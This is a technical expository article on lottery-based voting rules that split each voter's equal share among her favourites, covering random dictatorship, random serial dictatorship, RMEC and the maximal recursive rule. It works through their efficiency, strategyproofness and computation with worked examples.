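# Lotteries that split each voter's equal share of probability among her top-ranked alternatives: how they work, which fairness tests they pass, and what they cost to compute

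## Ranked ballots with ties, lotteries and the random dictator

Probabilistic social choice studies voting rules that return a lottery over the alternatives instead of a single winner. Voters rank the alternatives, and the rule uses their rankings to assign each alternative a probability. An example with two voters shows why such rules are useful. Suppose one voter prefers alternative a to alternative b, and the other prefers b to a. As Brandt (2017) points out in *Rolling the Dice*, no rule that names a single winner here can satisfy both anonymity (exchanging ballots between voters does not change the result) and neutrality (renaming the alternatives only renames the result in the same way). A lottery that gives each alternative probability 1/2 satisfies both.

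In one family of these rules, each of the n voters controls 1/n of the probability, which goes to alternatives she ranks first. If every voter has one favourite, this determines the lottery. If some voters have several, the rules in the family differ only in how they divide those voters' shares among their favourites. The equal-contribution rules split a voter's 1/n evenly among those of her favourites that score best on all voters' rankings.

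### Ballots and lotteries

A ranked ballot with ties is a voter's ordering of all m alternatives in which several may share a place. Braces mark a tie, so the ballot {a,b}, c puts a and b together in first place and c behind them. The alternatives in first place form the voter's top set, which is {a,b} on this ballot and {a} on the ballot a, b, c. A strict ballot has no ties. An approval ballot usually has many ties because it has only two levels, approved and not approved.

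A voter who has thought about the question can still have ties. *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) gives the example of assigning houses to people, where each alternative is a complete assignment. Someone who cares only about her own house is indifferent among all the assignments that give her the same one. With five people and five houses, her top set contains the 24 assignments that give her the house she likes best.

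A lottery divides a total weight of 1 among the alternatives. For example, 1/2 a + 1/2 b gives a and b half each. The weights may be probabilities, used to pick one winner at random, or shares of time or money. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah, 2017) gives the example of listeners voting on how much airtime a radio channel gives each genre of music. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) describes a city dividing its funds between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall.

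The arithmetic is the same however the weights are interpreted, but people may want different things from the result. When the weights are probabilities, the draw can select an alternative that most voters dislike. Brandt notes that this cannot happen when the weights are shares that everyone receives at the same time. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) notes that low randomness seems desirable in an election, so that the winner depends more on votes than on luck, while fairness in budgeting tends to spread the money around.

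### Comparing two lotteries

A ranked ballot carries no information about strength of preference. From the ballot a, b, c nobody can tell whether b is nearly as good as a or barely better than c, so nobody can work out the voter's expected utility from a lottery. The standard way round this is stochastic dominance (SD). Write y ≽ x when the voter likes y at least as much as x, and p(y) for the weight that lottery p gives to y. Then p is at least as good as q for this voter, by stochastic dominance, if

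$$\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{y \succeq x} q(y) \quad \text{for every alternative } x.$$

To compare lotteries p and q for a voter, we go down her ballot place by place and, at each place, add up the probability each lottery gives to the alternatives at that place or higher. If p's total is never below q's, p is at least as good for her. If it is also strictly larger at some place, p is SD-better. Tied alternatives enter the total together, so a voter with the ballot {a,b}, c does not mind how a lottery divides probability between a and b.

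Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, compare three lotteries for a voter with the ballot a, b, c. The running totals are:

| Lottery | a | a or b | a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 a + 1/3 c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 a + 1/3 b + 1/3 c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| b for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lottery 2/3 a + 1/3 c is SD-better than the even three-way lottery because its entry is higher in the column for a and equal in the others. Compared with b for certain, its entry is higher in the column for a but lower in the next, so stochastic dominance rightly leaves these two unranked. If a has utility 1, c has utility 0 and b has some utility u in between, then 2/3 a + 1/3 c is worth 2/3 and b for certain is worth u, and the ballot does not show which is larger. In general, p is at least as good as q by stochastic dominance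 exactly when p yields at least as much expected utility under every utility function that fits the ballot.

### Two standards of efficiency

Ex post efficiency is the weaker of the two standards in common use. An alternative a Pareto-dominates b when every voter likes a at least as much as b and at least one voter likes a more. A lottery is ex post efficient if it gives zero probability to every Pareto-dominated alternative. Whichever alternative is drawn, no other alternative would then be better for some voter and worse for none.

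SD-efficiency applies the same thought to whole lotteries. A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for some voter, by stochastic dominance. This implies ex post efficiency, because a lottery with weight on a dominated alternative can always improve by moving that weight to the alternative that dominates it. The converse fails, as a four-voter profile from Brandl and colleagues shows:

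- Voter 1: {a,c}, b, d
- Voter 2: {b,d}, a, c
- Voter 3: a, d, b, c
- Voter 4: b, c, a, d

No alternative dominates another here, so the uniform lottery, which gives 1/4 to each, is ex post efficient. Yet all four voters prefer 1/2 a + 1/2 b. For voter 1, both lotteries put 1/2 on her top set {a,c}, but the uniform lottery puts 1/4 on her last choice d, while the other puts nothing on it. For voter 3, the probability of her favourite a rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and that of her last choice c falls to zero. Voters 2 and 4 gain in the same way, as mirror images of voters 1 and 3.

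### Random dictatorship and Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship is the oldest rule that gives each voter an equal share. It draws one ballot uniformly at random and chooses the alternative ranked first on it. An alternative's probability is therefore the fraction of voters who rank it first. For example, if three voters submit a, b, c and two submit b, c, a, the lottery is 3/5 a + 2/5 b.

Random dictatorship is attractive because it is strategyproof. This means that a voter's honest ballot always gets her a lottery at least as good, by stochastic dominance, as any other ballot would, whatever the other voters do. The standard is demanding because lying must not benefit her under any utility function that fits her true ranking. Random dictatorship meets it because her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case she wants her true favourite on top.

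Few other rules are strategyproof. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each showed that a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either make one voter a dictator or restrict the outcome to at most two alternatives. Gibbard then allowed lotteries in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). He proved that on strict ballots every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot (unilateral) or can elect only two fixed alternatives (duple). For example, drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules.

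With at least three alternatives, random dictatorship is the only anonymous, strategyproof and ex post efficient rule on strict ballots. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. Ex post efficiency excludes duple rules from the mixture, because a rule that can elect only x or y would elect one of them even when every voter preferred a third alternative z to both. The remaining parts are unilateral rules. Suppose voter k's rule gave some probability to y although she prefers x. If the other ballots changed so that everyone preferred x to y, y would keep that probability, because the rule ignores those ballots, and ex post efficiency would fail again. Each part must therefore choose its own voter's favourite. Anonymity makes the parts equal in weight. If voter k alone ranks a first and everyone else ranks b first, a's probability is k's weight, and it must stay the same when k exchanges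 ballots with another voter.

The condition of three alternatives matters because, with only two, simple majority rule (with a coin toss for ties) also has all three properties, and it satisfies more people on average. In Brandt's example, two voters prefer a and one prefers b. Majority rule satisfies 2/3 of them, while random dictatorship satisfies 5/9 on average. However, random dictatorship gives the minority voter a 1/3 chance of getting her preferred alternative, and majority rule gives her none.

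Gibbard considered the theorem bad news, listing drawing a ballot from a hat among his "unattractive examples" of strategyproof rules. Brandt finds the result much more positive than its counterpart for rules without chance, because giving each voter an equal chance of being dictator is at least fair. The main drawback is that the rule leaves the outcome to chance even when voters nearly all agree. If 99 voters out of 100 share a favourite, the remaining voter's favourite still wins one time in a hundred, even if the other 99 all rank it last.

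Relaxing the demand for honesty helps only a little. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, requires only that voters with certain utility functions have no reason to lie. If these include voters who are nearly indifferent between their two best alternatives, no ex post efficient rule that meets the requirement can guarantee a probability much above k/n to an alternative that k of the n voters rank first. Random dictatorship already gives it k/n. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, let the rule draw a shortlist, from which a later procedure picks the winner. When voters may hold any beliefs about which shortlisted alternatives are likelier to win, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimous agreement.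 When voters treat all shortlisted alternatives as equally likely to win, a few other rules also qualify, such as those that draw two voters and shortlist both their favourites.

### What ties do to the random dictator

All of these theorems assume that no voter is indifferent between two alternatives. If ties are allowed, a voter may have several favourites, and random dictatorship then needs a further rule for choosing among them.

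Gibbard knew that his main theorem also fails when ballots can contain ties. His counterexample is a fixed dictator with a "prime henchman". The dictator gets his first choice, and if several alternatives tie for it, the henchman chooses among them. Nobody gains by lying under this rule. It isn't unilateral, since the henchman's ballot sometimes counts, and Gibbard shows that it isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple rules either. With three or more alternatives, an anonymous, strategyproof and ex post efficient rule for ballots with ties must still agree with random dictatorship whenever all the ballots are strict, so such rules can differ only when some ballot contains a tie.

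The obvious repair is to split each voter's share evenly over her whole top set. It goes wrong with two voters:

- Voter 1: {a,b}
- Voter 2: a, b

Voter 1 controls 1/2 of the probability and gives 1/4 to each of a and b. Voter 2 gives her 1/2 to a, so the result is 3/4 a + 1/4 b. But voter 1 is indifferent between a and b, and voter 2 prefers a, so b should have received nothing. Brandt remarks that simple extensions of this sort typically lack ex post efficiency.

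The waste can get worse with more voters. Suppose n − 1 voters rank a and b as tied, and one voter ranks a above b. Each of the n − 1 voters gives b a probability of 1/(2n), for a total of (n − 1)/(2n). With 100 voters, b wins with probability 0.495, even though no voter prefers it to a.

The even split fully respects voter 1's ballot but still fails, because it ignores other voters' preferences among the alternatives she ties. Giving her 1/n of the weight doesn't determine which of her favourites should receive it. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues identify this as the difficulty in adapting the random dictator to voters who like several outcomes equally. The rules in the family all differ in how they distribute this weight among a voter's favourites.

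### Random serial dictatorship

The best-known way to handle ties is random serial dictatorship (RSD), which some authors call random priority. It replaces Gibbard's henchman with a queue of voters. RSD orders the voters at random, with all n! orders equally likely, and starts with the full set of alternatives. The first voter keeps only her favourites, the second keeps only her favourites among those left, and so on through the queue. If several alternatives remain at the end, every voter is indifferent among them, and RSD as Brandl and colleagues define it divides the weight equally among them. An alternative's probability is its average weight over all the orders.

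In the two-voter profile, the voters can go in only two orders. If voter 1 goes first, she keeps {a,b}, and voter 2 then narrows it to {a}. If voter 2 goes first, she keeps only {a}, which leaves voter 1 nothing to decide. RSD therefore selects a with probability 1, whereas the even split wasted probability 1/4 on b.

A slightly larger profile shows where a voter's share ends up under RSD. Let voter 1 submit {a,b}, c, let voters 2 and 3 both submit a, b, c, and let voter 4 submit b, a, c. Whenever voter 2, 3 or 4 comes first in the random order, her single favourite wins, which puts probability 1/2 on a and 1/4 on b. Voter 1 comes first in the remaining quarter of cases, and the next voter breaks her tie. That voter prefers a two times out of three, so voter 1's quarter divides into 1/6 for a and 1/12 for b. The final lottery is 2/3 a + 1/3 b, whereas splitting voter 1's share evenly would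 give 5/8 a + 3/8 b.

RSD restores ex post efficiency in general. Suppose a dominates b. No voter ranks a below b, so whenever b remains, a does too. A voter who strictly prefers a will eliminate b on her turn if it is still there. RSD is also strategyproof, because a voter's ballot does not affect which alternatives remain when her turn comes, and an honest ballot guarantees that the outcome is one of her favourites among them.

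RSD's weakness is that its exact weights, which a radio channel or a city treasurer would need, are computationally hard to calculate, even though anyone can run it once by shuffling a list of names. The Rank Maximal Equal Contribution rule (RMEC) of Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah doesn't use a random order of voters. It chooses among a voter's favourites based on how all the voters rank them.

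## How the rule scores alternatives and splits each voter's share

The four-voter profile from the last section illustrates how RMEC handles a tie. Voter 1 ranks a and b equally, above c. Voters 2 and 3 rank a first, then b, then c, and voter 4 ranks b first, then a, then c. Three voters put a first and only two put b first, so voter 1's quarter of the probability goes entirely to a. The resulting lottery is 3/4 a + 1/4 b, compared with 2/3 a + 1/3 b under RSD and 5/8 a + 3/8 b under the even split.

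### The rule in four steps

Aziz and colleagues define the rule as follows.

1. For each alternative a, count the voters who put it in first place, in second place and so on. If r_j(a) is the number who put it in place j, the list r(a) = (r_1(a), …, r_m(a)) is its rank vector.
2. Compare rank vectors from the first place down. At the first place where two vectors differ, the one with the larger number is better, whatever comes after.
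3. For each voter i, find F(i), the set of alternatives in her top set that have the best rank vector among her favourites.
4. Add 1/(n|F(i)|) to the probability of each alternative in F(i), where |F(i)| is the number of alternatives in F(i).

The probability of a is therefore

$$p(a) \;=\; \sum_{i \,:\, a \in F(i)} \frac{1}{n\,|F(i)|}.$$

A place here means a level on the ballot, so on the ballot {a,b}, c, alternative c is in second place even though two alternatives are ahead of it. A ballot with many ties uses few places and adds nothing to the remaining entries of the rank vectors.

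A voter's own ballot doesn't affect which of her favourites wins the comparison in step 3, because it adds one first place to each of them. Her ballot determines which alternatives are eligible for her share, and the other n − 1 voters choose among them. Gibbard gave this choice to a single henchman, and RSD gives it to the other voters in sequence.

RMEC also splits each share only once, whereas its relative, the maximal recursive rule, repeats the split inside smaller and smaller sets.

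### Five voters and six alternatives

Aziz and colleagues illustrate the rule with this profile:

- Voter 1: {a,b,c,f}, d, e
- Voter 2: {b,d}, e, {a,c,f}
- Voter 3: {a,e,f}, d, b, c
- Voter 4: c, d, e, {a,f}, b
- Voter 5: {c,d}, {e,a,b,f}

Take d as an example of the counting. Voters 2 and 5 put it first, and voters 1, 3 and 4 put it second, so its rank vector starts with 2 and 3 and has zeros after that. No ballot uses more than five places, so we can leave out the sixth entry. From best to worst, the rank vectors are:

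| Alternative | Rank vector |
|---|---|
| c | (3, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| d | (2, 3, 0, 0, 0) |
| a and f | (2, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| b | (2, 1, 1, 0, 1) |
| e | (1, 2, 2, 0, 0) |

Alternatives a, f and b have the same first three entries. The fourth entry puts a and f ahead of b, because voter 4 ranks a and f fourth and b fifth.

Each voter now has 1/5 to contribute:

- Voter 1 has four favourites. Of these, c has the most first places, so c gets her 1/5.
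- Voter 2's favourites b and d have two first places each. Her 1/5 goes to d, which has three second places to b's one.
- Voter 3's favourites a and f have the same rank vector, and it is better than e's. They get 1/10 each.
- Voter 4 has only one favourite, c, which gets her 1/5.
- Voter 5's 1/5 goes to c, which has three first places to d's two.

The result is 1/10 a + 3/5 c + 1/5 d + 1/10 f. The rule had to split voter 3's share between a and f because every voter ranks them equally, so any score based on places would be the same for both.

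The comparison does more here than remove Pareto-dominated alternatives. None of the six alternatives is dominated, so a rule that only removed dominated favourites and split each voter's share evenly over the rest would give all six some probability, with only 7/20 for c and 3/20 for b. RMEC concentrates the probability on alternatives that do well across the electorate, which leaves some voters worse off. Voter 2's favourites, b and d, together get 1/5 under RMEC, compared with 7/20 under the even split. Voter 4 gains, because her favourite c rises from 7/20 to 3/5.

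### Turning the comparison into weights

The place-by-place comparison comes from matching theory. In *Rank-Maximal Matchings*, Irving, Kavitha and colleagues consider applicants who rank posts, where each post can go to one applicant. They describe a matching by how many applicants get their first choice, how many get their second, and so on. A matching is rank-maximal if its list of counts is best when compared from the first entry down. Finding one takes a clever algorithm, because there are many ways to hand out the first choices and some leave fewer second choices available. RMEC doesn't need such a search, because each alternative has one fixed rank vector and the rule only has to compare them.

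Ordinary sums give the same comparison if the weights fall steeply enough from one place to the next. Michail explains why this works for matchings in *Reducing Rank-Maximal to Maximum Weight Matching*. If each rank is worth n times the rank below it, and a matching has fewer than n pairs, no collection of lower-ranked pairs can make up for losing a higher-ranked one. For votes, Aziz and colleagues use the weights n^m, n^(m−1), …, 1, which also fall by a factor of n at each step.

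In the five-voter example, with weights of 625, 125, 25, 5 and 1, alternative c scores 3 × 625 + 25 + 5 = 1,905 and d scores 2 × 625 + 3 × 125 = 1,625. A factor of n between successive weights is only just enough, since an alternative with one first place and four fifth places would score 629, while one that all five voters put second would score 625.

These weights depend on the number of voters, because if the factor stayed at 5 as the electorate grew, enough second places would outweigh a first place. The weights also become very large, so it is easier to compare the vectors entry by entry.

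### The family of equal-contribution rules

The procedure works with any strictly decreasing scores s_1 > s_2 > … > s_m, not just such steep ones. An alternative gets s_j points from every voter who puts it in place j, and each voter's 1/n is then split equally among the highest-scoring alternatives in her top set. Aziz and colleagues call this the maximal equal contribution rule for the scores s. Every such rule is an equal-contribution rule, and RMEC is the one whose scores fall by a factor of n at each place.

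The scores could instead be evenly spaced, such as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Borda's rule, an 18th-century voting method, uses this spacing. With m alternatives, it gives m − 1 points for first place and one point fewer for each place below. The lowest score can be either 0 or 1, because every voter ranks every alternative exactly once and so only the gaps between scores affect the comparison.

The table gives the totals in the five-voter example under evenly spaced scores, scores that halve at each place, and RMEC's weights.

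| Alternative | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 625, 125, 25, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 19 | 46 | 1,405 |
| b | 18 | 45 | 1,401 |
| c | 20 | 54 | 1,905 |
| d | 22 | 56 | 1,625 |
| e | 19 | 40 | 925 |
| f | 19 | 46 | 1,405 |

With evenly spaced scores, voters 1 and 4 still contribute to c, and voter 2 still contributes to d. Voter 5's share moves from c to d because d now has 22 points and c has 20. Voter 3's favourites a, e and f all have 19 points, so each gets a third of her 1/5. The lottery becomes 2/5 c + 2/5 d + 1/15 a + 1/15 e + 1/15 f.

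Ties allow more than one definition of a Borda score. Brandt notes that Borda scores can also be computed from majority margins, where the margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. In this example, each alternative's margins add up to 7 for d, 3 for c, −2 each for a, e and f, and −4 for b. The order is the same as with the scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so the lottery is the same.

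### What the choice of scores decides

The scores determine how much lower places can make up for first places. Compared with d, alternative c has one more first place, one more third and one more fourth, but three fewer second places. So c is ahead exactly when s_1 + s_3 + s_4 is larger than 3s_2. If the scores halve at each place, d still leads by 56 to 54, but if they fall by a factor of three (81, 27, 9, 3, 1), c leads by 255 to 243.

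Voter 5 likes c and d equally. Giving her share to d rather than c helps voters 2 and 3, who rank c last, but hurts voters 1 and 4, who have c among their favourites and d as their second choice. RMEC gives her share to c because more voters rank it first, while evenly spaced scores would give it to d because no voter ranks it below second.

Voter 3's share also depends on the gaps between scores lower in the ranking. Alternative a outscores e when the gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between third and fourth. Evenly spaced scores make these gaps equal, which produces the three-way split. With the scores 10, 9, 8, 4, 1, the gap between third and fourth is larger, so e beats a and f by 44 to 41 and receives voter 3's whole share.

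The other three voters contribute to the same alternatives under every rule in the family. For voter 4 this is obvious, as she has only one favourite. For voters 1 and 2, we can look at running totals. Write R_j(x) for the number of voters who put x in place j or higher. A standard rearrangement of sums then gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\,\bigl(r_j(x)-r_j(y)\bigr) \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} (s_j-s_{j+1})\,\bigl(R_j(x)-R_j(y)\bigr).$$

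The left side is x's point lead over y. On the right, every gap s_j − s_{j+1} is positive. So if x's running totals are never below y's and are higher somewhere, x outscores y under all strictly decreasing scores. Airiau, Aziz and colleagues (2023) use the same rearrangement in *Portioning using ordinal preferences* to link scores with stochastic dominance. In the example, d's running totals are 2, 5, 5, 5, 5 and b's are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, so voter 2 always contributes to d. Voter 1 always contributes to c for the same reason. Every rule in the family therefore gives at least 2/5 to c and 1/5 to d here, and only the other 2/5 depends on the scores.

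The running totals also explain why these rules avoid the waste of the even split. If a Pareto-dominates b, every voter who puts b in her top set puts a there too. When ballots have different numbers of places, a ranks at least as high as b on every ballot and higher on at least one. So a has the higher total, and b gets no probability.

This argument needs scores that respond to every improvement in an alternative's position. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* considers a broader class of methods, which rank the alternatives by any function of their rank vectors. One of them, *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) explains, is the Minimal Compromise rule, which looks only at the worst place any voter gives an alternative. Suppose we used that score to split shares in this profile:

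- Voter 1: {a,b}, c
- Voter 2: a, b, c
- Voter 3: c, {a,b}

Both a and b are ranked second at worst, so they tie and the rule splits voter 1's 1/3 between them. Alternative b gets 1/6 even though a dominates it. Any equal-contribution rule puts a ahead of b, because voter 2 ranks a first and b second.

### When the scores make no difference

If no ballot contains a tie, every equal-contribution rule is random dictatorship, because F(i) contains only voter i's favourite, which receives her whole share regardless of the scores.

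The scores also make no difference on approval ballots, which have only two places. One alternative gets more points than another exactly when more voters approve it, so every rule in the family gives each voter's share to the most widely approved of the alternatives she approves. Two equal-contribution rules can therefore differ only when at least one voter has several favourites and at least one ballot uses three or more places.

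An example from Airiau and colleagues shows what these rules leave out when voters submit strict ballots. Five employees decide how their company should divide its donations among the charities a, b, c, d and e:

- Frances, George and Helena: a, b, c, d, e
- Ingrid: e, b, c, d, a
- John: c, a, e, d, b

Random dictatorship, and therefore every equal-contribution rule, gives 3/5 of the money to a and 1/5 each to c and e. Charity b gets nothing, though four of the five employees rank it second. Airiau and colleagues consider this a good result if the employees care much more about their first choice than about the rest, but they also think it plausible that the four consider b a good compromise. Using evenly spaced scores would still leave b with nothing, because an equal-contribution rule uses a voter's lower rankings only to choose among her favourites.

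Voters who really are indifferent can produce a compromise by ranking alternatives equally. If the four employees had each tied b with their first choice, charity b would have four first places, a three, and e one. All four employees' shares would then go to b, so the lottery would be 4/5 b + 1/5 c.

### Giving everything to the best scorer

A simpler rule would use the scores to choose the alternative with the best rank vector, drawing at random only to break ties. Aziz and colleagues reject this rule with an example in which two voters rank a above b and a third ranks b above a. The rank vectors are (2, 1) for a and (1, 2) for b, so a wins with certainty. The third voter's first choice gets no probability, and the result would be the same without her vote. RMEC instead selects a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3.

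In the five-voter example, this simpler rule would choose c with certainty, even though it is the last choice of voters 2 and 3. With evenly spaced scores, the rule would choose d instead, but in the charity example it would give all the money to a, which has 15 Borda points and is Ingrid's last choice. Under either scoring, the rule compares all the alternatives with each other, so a minority's favourites have to beat the majority's. RMEC compares each voter's favourites only with each other.

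Airiau and colleagues study rules that treat scores as a measure of each voter's satisfaction. If each voter on the three ballots above scores her favourite 1 and the other alternative 0, and a has probability r, the voters' expected scores are r, r and 1 − r. Their sum is largest when r = 1, which again leaves the minority voter with nothing. The lowest of the three is largest when r = 1/2, which gives both alternatives the same probability even though more voters prefer a. The product r²(1 − r) is largest when r = 2/3, which matches RMEC.

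This agreement doesn't generally extend to other scores. Airiau and colleagues prove that rules maximizing the product can return irrational probabilities unless the scores separate only the first place or only the last place from the rest. Under RMEC, each contribution is 1/n divided by a whole number, so the probabilities are always rational.

### Making probability proportional to scores

A lottery could instead give each alternative a probability proportional to its Borda score. Heckelman (2003), in *Probabilistic Borda rule voting*, shows that this method keeps the standard properties of Borda's rule in a probabilistic form. The method also gives minorities some influence, but it can choose an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative.

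Brandt gives an example with three voters who submit a, b, c and two who submit b, c, a. The Borda scores are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c, so the lottery is 6/15 a + 7/15 b + 2/15 c. This gives c a chance of winning even though all five voters prefer b to c. Similarly, the charities' Borda scores are 15, 12, 12, 5 and 6, so d gets a tenth of the money although every employee ranks c above d.

We can see where the waste comes from by producing the same lottery another way. On strict ballots, we draw one voter and two alternatives at random and choose the alternative she prefers. An alternative's Borda score on her ballot is the number of alternatives she ranks below it, which is also the number of pairs it wins. In Brandt's example, five voters and three possible pairs give 15 equally likely draws. Alternative c wins the two draws in which a voter with the ballot b, c, a is drawn with the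 pair {a,c}, because her preferred alternative b isn't in the pair. Equal-contribution rules give c no probability in this example because no voter ranks it first.

Proportional lotteries can also be adjusted to favour the leading alternatives. For strict ballots, Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, allow scores such as the number of first places raised to a power k. With k = 1 this is random dictatorship. As k grows, the probability of the alternative with the most first places approaches 1. In Brandt's example, a has three first places and b has two, so a's probability is 3/5 when k = 1, 9/13 when k = 2 and about 0.88 when k = 5. At k = 5, the two voters who put b first control only about 0.12 of the probability, whereas an equal-contribution rule leaves them with 2/5 whatever scores it uses.

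## Repeating the split inside smaller sets

The maximal recursive rule (MR), the forerunner of RMEC, scores alternatives only by first places and uses lower places only when it repeats the split. Aziz proposed it in 2013, in *Maximal Recursive Rule*, as an alternative to RSD with a lottery that is easy to compute. *A Generalization of Probabilistic Serial to Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz and Stursberg, 2014) lists RSD and MR as the two known extensions of random dictatorship to ballots with ties.

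### Why one round is not enough

Under MR, an alternative's score is the number of top sets that contain it. In the first round, each voter splits her 1/n equally among her highest-scoring favourites. This is already better than splitting it evenly over her whole top set, a rule that Aziz (2016) calls proportional plurality in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*. When one voter ties a and b at the top and the other ranks a above b, the even split wastes 1/4 on b. Under MR, a gets everything because it is in two top sets and b is in only one.

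One round still fails on these ballots:

- Voter 1: {a,b}, c
- Voter 2: c, a, b

Each alternative is in exactly one top set, so voter 1 gives 1/4 to each of a and b, and voter 2 gives 1/2 to c. But a dominates b, since voter 1 is indifferent between them and voter 2 ranks a second and b third. Voter 2's preference for a over b doesn't affect the score, which counts only first places. RMEC avoids the problem because a's rank vector (1, 1, 0) is better than b's (1, 0, 1).

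MR corrects the mistake by holding a second round with only a and b. Of these two, voter 2 prefers a, so a now has a score of 2 and b has 1. Both voters choose a, which receives the full 1/2 that a and b held between them. The final lottery is 1/2 a + 1/2 c, the same as under RMEC and RSD.

### The algorithm

MR divides a total weight v among the alternatives in a set S. At the start, S contains all the alternatives and v is 1.

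1. If every voter is indifferent among all the alternatives in S, divide v equally among them and stop.
2. Otherwise, find each voter's favourites within S. Score each alternative by the number of voters who have it among these favourites.
3. Let each voter control v/n, and split it equally among her highest-scoring favourites.
4. Find the smallest non-empty intersections of the voters' sets of favourites.
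5. Add up the weight inside each of these intersections, and start again at step 1 with the intersection as S and its weight as v.

If T(i,S) is the set of voter i's highest-scoring favourites in S, step 3 gives alternative a the weight

$$\frac{v}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,a\in T(i,S)}\frac{1}{|T(i,S)|}.$$

This is the formula for an equal-contribution rule, scaled down from 1 to v. Only the score is different.

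Step 4 needs an example. Aziz takes the sets {a,b,c,d}, {a,b}, {d,e,f} and {f}. The first and third overlap in {d}. The smallest non-empty intersections are {a,b}, {d} and {f}, because none of them contains a smaller one. (A set counts as an intersection of itself.)

We can find these sets without listing every intersection. First, we drop any alternative if another belongs to all the same sets and at least one more. This removes c, because a shares its set {a,b,c,d} and is also in {a,b}. It also removes e, because f shares its set {d,e,f} and is also in {f}. Then we group the remaining alternatives that belong to exactly the same sets, which puts a and b together and leaves d and f on their own.

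Dropping alternatives loses no weight. If we drop c because of a, every voter who has c among her favourites also has a among them, and a has the higher score, so no voter gave c any weight in step 3.

The rule needs further rounds because one round can determine how much a smallest set gets in total but cannot separate its members. Two alternatives in the same smallest set are favourites of exactly the same voters, so they have the same score and receive the same weight.

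The total for a voter's top set, however, does not change after the first round, because later rounds only move weight within the smallest sets, and each of these lies either entirely inside her top set or entirely outside it. Aziz observes that each further round settles the total for one more place on every ballot.

The process ends after at most m rounds. If a voter isn't indifferent among all of S, her favourites are only part of S, so no smallest set can be the whole of S. Each round therefore shrinks the sets, until step 1 applies to all of them.

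Brandl and colleagues also write RSD recursively, but their version removes each voter once she has chosen, so it branches into all n! orders. MR instead branches into separate sets of alternatives, at most m at any stage, and all n voters take part in the division inside each set.

### When one round does suffice

On strict ballots, the smallest sets contain one alternative each, so the rule stops after one round and gives the same lottery as random dictatorship.

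One round also suffices on approval ballots. Alternatives in the same smallest set have the same approvers, and an approval ballot has only two levels, so every voter is indifferent among them. MR and RMEC therefore both reduce to the conditional utilitarian rule, which Aziz and colleagues study in *Fair mixing* and credit to Duddy (2015). The rule has this name because a voter first makes sure that her share goes to something she likes, and then chooses what helps the most other people.

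MR can therefore differ from RMEC only on profiles where the equal-contribution rules can also differ from one another.

### Three voters and five alternatives

Aziz illustrates the rule with these ballots:

- Voter 1: {a,b,c,d}, e
- Voter 2: {a,b}, {c,d}, e
- Voter 3: {c,e}, a, d, b

Alternatives a, b and c are each in two top sets, while d and e are in one. Voter 1 splits her 1/3 among a, b and c. Voter 2 splits hers between a and b, and voter 3 gives hers to c. The first round gives:

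| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Voter 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | 5/18 | 5/18 | 8/18 |

The top sets of voters 1 and 3 intersect in {c}, and voter 2's top set {a,b} contains no smaller intersection. So the smallest sets are {a,b}, with weight 10/18, and {c}, with weight 8/18. Since {c} has only one alternative, its weight needs no further splitting.

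Inside {a,b}, voters 1 and 2 are still indifferent, but voter 3 prefers a. Alternative a now scores 3 and b scores 2, so all three voters give their parts of the 10/18 to a. The final lottery is 5/9 a + 4/9 c.

RMEC gives a and c probability 1/2 each. Both have two first places and one second place, while b has two first places and one fourth. Voter 1 therefore splits her share between a and c, voter 2 gives hers to a, and voter 3 gives hers to c.

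RSD also gives 1/2 a + 1/2 c. If voter 2 comes first in the random order, a wins, because voter 3 later removes b. If voter 3 comes first, c wins, because both other voters prefer it to e. If voter 1 comes first, the next voter decides between {a,b} and c, so a and c each win half the time.

### How a weaker alternative helps a

Voters 2 and 3 end up contributing to the same alternatives under MR and RMEC, so the difference comes from voter 1. Under RMEC, she gives 1/6 to each of a and c. Under MR, she first gives 1/9 to each of a, b and c, and the 1/9 for b then passes to a. Her final contribution is 2/9 to a and 1/9 to c, so a receives 1/18 more than under RMEC.

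But b should not have received that 1/9, because a dominates it. Voter 3's ballot shows this only after the first round has fixed the total for {a,b}, so b's weight cannot return to c. If b had not been on the ballots, voter 1 would have split her share between a and c, and MR would have given each 1/2.

Adding more alternatives like b makes the effect larger. Suppose there are k of them, which voters 1 and 2 tie with a and voter 3 ranks below a. Voter 1 then splits her share k + 2 ways, and everything except c's part ends up with a. The probability of a is

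$$\frac13+\frac13\cdot\frac{k+1}{k+2},$$

which is 5/9 for k = 1, about 0.63 for k = 8, and close to 2/3 when k is very large. RMEC gives a and c 1/2 each for every k. A group that proposes projects for a city budget could exploit this under MR by submitting several slightly worse versions of its own project.

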